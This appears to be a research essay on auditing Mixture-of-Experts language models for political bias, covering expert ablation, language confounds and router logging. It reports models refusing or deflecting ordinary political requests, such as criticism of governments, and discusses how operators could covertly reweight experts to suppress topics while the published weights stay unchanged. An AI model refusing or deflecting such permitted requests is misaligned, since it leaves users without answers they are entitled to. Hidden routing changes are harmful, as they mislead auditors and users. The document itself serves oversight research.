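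The first word of an answer might set its stance, much as it can set its format, since an answer that begins with "Yes" usually goes on to defend that position. If so, an expert that matters only at the first word could determine the whole answer while contributing little when averaged over all tokens. Testing the first few tokens separately would be worthwhile.

#### Scoring the answers

To score stance, the auditor could follow Zhang and colleagues' study of political neurons, which had GPT-4o-mini rate each answer as left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (1) and averaged the ratings. But a change in how often the model refuses can distort this average. Suppose a model gives 60 left-leaning answers and 20 right-leaning ones, and refuses 20 questions. Its average over the 80 answers is −0.5. If switching off some experts ends the refusals and all 20 new answers lean right, the average moves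 to −0.2, though none of the original answers has changed. The auditor should therefore measure stance only on questions that the model answers both before and after the experts are switched off, and report refusals and deflections separately.

The remaining measurements would test for damage. Factual questions on the same policies would show whether the model has lost knowledge of the subject, and general benchmarks would show whether it has become worse overall. A set of dangerous requests would show whether it still refuses them.

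### Language as a confound and as a tool

Some experts mainly serve one language, and a careless auditor could mistake them for political ones. Suppose an expert runs on 10% of tokens in English and 30% in Chinese, whatever the opinion expressed. If 80% of the arguments for a policy are in English and 80% of those against it are in Chinese, the expert will run on 14% of tokens in the arguments for the policy and 26% in those against it. Gurgurov and colleagues found that the stance of models varies with the language of the question, so a political dataset could easily have this kind of imbalance by accident.

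Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found where such experts are in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for most of its use across the languages they compared. These experts were common in the early and late layers and rarer in the middle. Chen and colleagues then blocked the experts exclusive to each language and tested the model on mathematics problems in that language:

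| Exclusive experts blocked in | Swahili | Bengali | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layers | 54.8% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Early layers | 6.8% | 53.6% | 84.4% |
| Middle layers | 48.0% | 84.0% | 90.0% |
| Late layers | 20.4% | 72.4% | 87.6% |

A political audit that compared refusals in Chinese with answers in English would probably pick up many of these experts. Switching them off could change the reply because the model could no longer interpret the question. Balancing the languages avoids most of this problem, as does giving more weight to candidates in the middle layers.

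Differences between languages can also help find experts. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used the fact that a model may answer a question correctly in Romanian but not in Bengali. They asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B hundreds of obscure factual questions in 12 to 42 languages. For each question, they looked for experts with more router weight in the languages where the model answered correctly.

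To remove experts that were only related to language or to answering questions in general, they left out the first and last few layers and excluded experts that ranked among the most heavily weighted on more than 5% of the questions in a dataset. They also subtracted each expert's average weight in a language from its weight on each question in that language. For example, suppose an expert has a weight of 0.06 on a question in Chinese and 0.05 in English. If its averages are 0.05 in Chinese and 0.02 in English, the question raises its weight by 0.01 in Chinese and 0.03 in English, a larger increase in English despite the lower weight.

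Because a 5% threshold alone would let through too many false positives, Bandarkar and colleagues also required a minimum difference in weight, and kept at most 25 experts per question. On average they found 20 in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 in Qwen3, about 0.3% of each model's experts. They then blocked those experts and asked the question again.

| Experts blocked | Correct answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air | Correct answers lost, Qwen3 |
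|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The middle row is the most useful for a political audit. If blocking the experts found for a question about rent control also changed the model's answers on immigration, those experts would be handling politics in general. If it changed only the answers on rent control, they would be specific to that policy.

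An auditor could use the same method on questions that a model refuses in some languages and answers in others, but would need many languages. With three languages in each group, the lowest p-value this kind of rank test can give is 0.05. To pass the Bonferroni threshold for DeepSeek-V3 on a single question, the auditor would need at least 21 languages and perfect separation between the two groups. Paraphrasing the question in English would avoid the language confound, but Bandarkar and colleagues found that paraphrases worked less well than translations. On one of their datasets, GLM-4.5-Air lost 34.5% of its correct answers with paraphrases and 50.1% with translations.

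The method also worked markedly less well when the model already answered correctly in more than 80% of the languages, so a refusal that a model gives in nearly every language may be just as hard to trace. Promoting the experts did not help the model answer in languages where it had failed. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the experts depend on information from earlier layers that was missing in those languages. Experts needed for a political answer might likewise be unable to produce one on their own.

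### What testing the outputs already reveals

Auditors can learn a great deal about a model's political behaviour without inspecting its internals. Liu and colleagues worked entirely from written answers, and their sample included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outsiders can't inspect the experts in these models, if they have any. The Chinese-developed models refused 59.7% of requests that involved organizing other people and 32.6% of those that only expressed an opinion. They also refused requests to organize support for the government, which suggests that they react to collective action as well as to dissent. The American models in the sample also refused more often when a request concerned China (22.9%) than when it concerned foreign democracies (0.0%).

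When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese-developed models deflected in 23% of their answers, compared with 2% in English. For example, they sent the user to official channels or hedged so heavily that the answer was of little use. The gap in explicit refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries shrank from about 62 percentage points in English to about 20 in Chinese. Part of that change is a switch from refusing to deflecting, so counting only refusals would overstate how much more equally the models treat China and other countries when they answer in Chinese.

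*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* found a similar pattern when it asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics that China had censored. Only 12 topics produced no answer. For another 72, R1's written reasoning contained keywords from the topic, but its final answer contained none. Neither happened with any of 20 neutral topics.

Output tests can separate how a model classifies a request from how it responds to it. Liu and colleagues asked the same Chinese-developed models to classify the requests instead of helping with them. The three models that never refused this task correctly identified criticism without any organizing 95.2% of the time. But in the English experiment, the four models refused 42% of requests for such criticism when it opposed the government. An expert that distinguished criticism from organizing would therefore track a difference that the models' refusals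 often don't reflect.

An audit of experts would start from results like these and look for their causes. It could show whether the same experts are involved when a model refuses in English and deflects in Chinese, which the answers alone can't reveal. If so, correcting one behaviour might also correct the other. Otherwise, a developer could remove the refusals and still be left with the deflections.

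### What router logs could add

A company that runs an MoE model could log which experts the model uses. DeepSeek-V3 selects 464 routed experts for each token, so recording their ID numbers and routing weights would take about 1.4 kilobytes per token, or 1.4 megabytes for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Recording what each expert adds would take about 6.7 gigabytes for the same answer. Companies could therefore log routing routinely, but could log the experts' contributions only for small samples.

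The most promising use is probably to flag answers for review. Te Lintelo and colleagues train a small network to predict from the router's scores whether a model will show a certain behaviour. Someone could train a similar network to recognize deflections, but it would have to beat a classifier that uses only the text of the answer, which is cheaper and needs no access to the model.

An audit would have to log which experts the model uses throughout its answer. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) compared pairs of prompts, such as requests to explain one concept in plain or in mathematical language. The model used nearly the same experts for both prompts while reading them. Once it began to write, expert use differed sharply for some pairs and stayed similar for others, and the prompts gave no indication of which would happen. A log of the prompt alone could therefore miss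 where expert use begins to differ between two political answers.

Even a complete log omits attention, the shared experts and the direction of each expert's output. Some decisions also happen outside the model. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, for example, DeepSeek's interface rejected four of the 646 prompts with an error message.

Logs could be more valuable for checking that the model in use is the one an auditor tested. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter model that Perplexity had presented as free of censorship. A compressed version, which stored each parameter in 8 bits, refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision version answered. An engineer at Perplexity confirmed that the company was serving the compressed version. For an MoE model, an auditor could run the same prompts through the tested version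 and compare its routing with the company's logs. Differences would be a good reason to repeat the tests, though they wouldn't prove that the answers had changed.

### The case for auditing experts, and the case against

Experts are attractive to audit mainly because they are ready-made units. An auditor of a dense model has to decide which neurons or directions to examine, while an MoE model is already divided into parts that either run or don't. Herbst and colleagues found that neurons inside experts tend to respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out that separate experts make it easier to see which components produced a result, but that the design also allows more redundancy and that routing is sensitive and variable.

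Changing the router also takes little compute. Te Lintelo and colleagues can train their predictor in less than five minutes on a single H100, and then only have to add fixed numbers to the router's scores. Removing those numbers restores the original model exactly. This is an advantage over retraining, but not over adding a steering direction to the residual stream, which is equally easy to undo.

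The labels given to experts are a serious weakness of such an audit. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it, and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 would fall into one group. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, they fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for features chosen at random. The typical expert is therefore somewhat more coherent than a random collection but far from having one subject, so an auditor who switched off a "politics" expert might also be removing features from ten other groups.

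Lasy and colleagues kept each feature for only one expert, which may have separated some related features and made experts look more mixed than they are. Even so, they found that descriptions listing several subjects predicted an expert's use better (a score of 0.49) than descriptions based on the words it processes (0.30).

Experts may also be the wrong place to look. If attention heads help make the decision, as they do in the dense models Frank studied, an audit limited to experts might find only the components that carry it out.

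Access is the most practical obstacle. Anyone with the hardware can inspect the experts of a model with public weights, but outsiders need the company's permission to inspect those of a closed model. Te Lintelo and colleagues assume that the developer can see and change everything, while outside users see only the answers. Most public scrutiny of closed models will therefore have to rely on outputs, unless regulators or contracts require companies to give auditors more access.

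The same imbalance makes misuse easy. The method that te Lintelo and colleagues present as a way to keep assistants neutral could also let companies or governments stop a model from discussing topics they find inconvenient. Nobody has shown that reweighting experts can push a model to the left or right, but an operator who wanted to do so could already try the steering methods that work in dense models.

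Such a change would be hard to detect from the model's files, because the weights stay the same. An auditor who checked an open model's published weights would find nothing wrong, even while users of a particular service received altered answers. The best defence would be to test that service's outputs. Comparing its router logs with those of the original model would help to explain any difference.

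### Training models to specialize more clearly

If experts in current models are too mixed to audit easily, developers could train models with more distinct experts. *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases* (Tarun, Meister and Bosselut, 2026) did this by assigning experts to categories of text. During training, the method adds a small bonus (usually 0.03) to the router's scores for the experts assigned to a token's category. Like the bias that DeepSeek-V3 uses to balance loads, the bonus affects only which experts run, not how much weight they get. Other experts can still run if their scores are high enough.

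In one experiment, Swahili made up 0.85% of the training text and was assigned four experts. Switching those four off raised the model's prediction loss on Swahili by 107.1%. In a model trained without the bonus, switching off the four experts used most for Swahili raised the loss by only 9.3%. Training can therefore make a small category depend heavily on a few known experts, which is what an auditor would want.

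Politics would probably be a harder case than Swahili. Political text shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with other English text, so the closest comparison in the study is legal text. In the largest model, assigning experts to legal text lowered the loss on that text by 0.08% if the bonus stayed on after training. With the bonus removed, it raised the loss on legal text by 0.05% and on general English by 0.25%. These differences are tiny, and they measure prediction quality rather than how well the legal experts separated. But they suggest that a separate set of political experts would improve performance little, so a developer's reason for adding them would have to be oversight.

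Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, also found that strict separation lowers performance. They trained small models on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts, and reserved four experts for each language. Models that sent every token to its own language's experts performed worse than models that learned their routing freely. The best models used the reserved experts for only about half of the tokens, those most distinctive of a language, and could route digits, punctuation and other common tokens to any expert. The share of distinctive tokens would surely be much smaller in political text.

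Falke and colleagues also confirmed Qiu and colleagues' report that balancing the load over more text lets experts specialize. They found that the choice of balancing method made little difference. Balancing over more text is the easiest change for a developer to make, because it requires no labels.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* redesigns the experts so that each reads a single direction in the model's internal state and writes a single direction, which makes its output easy to translate into words. Even so, only about 15% of the 8,192 experts had one clear subject, and 65% were moderately mixed. Steering the model towards an expert for time raised the probability of time-related words by a median of 321%. The effects were much weaker for the most political categories, at 20% for military words and 19% for legal ones.

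All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those people use for political questions. The geometric-routing models have 76 to 84 million parameters, about 8,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-V3. The largest models tested by Tarun and colleagues and by Falke and colleagues have 10.6 billion and 9.6 billion, about 60 to 70 times fewer than DeepSeek-V3. Tarun and colleagues also trained most of their models on only 10 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3, although the bonus still helped in a run of 100 billion tokens.

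A developer who assigned experts to politics would also have to decide which training documents count as political. This is hard even for topics, since a report on hospital waiting times could be about health or about the government. To get experts for stance, someone would have to label documents as left-wing or right-wing. The resulting model might be easier to audit, but it would also have a set of experts for each side, and an operator could reduce the influence of either set.
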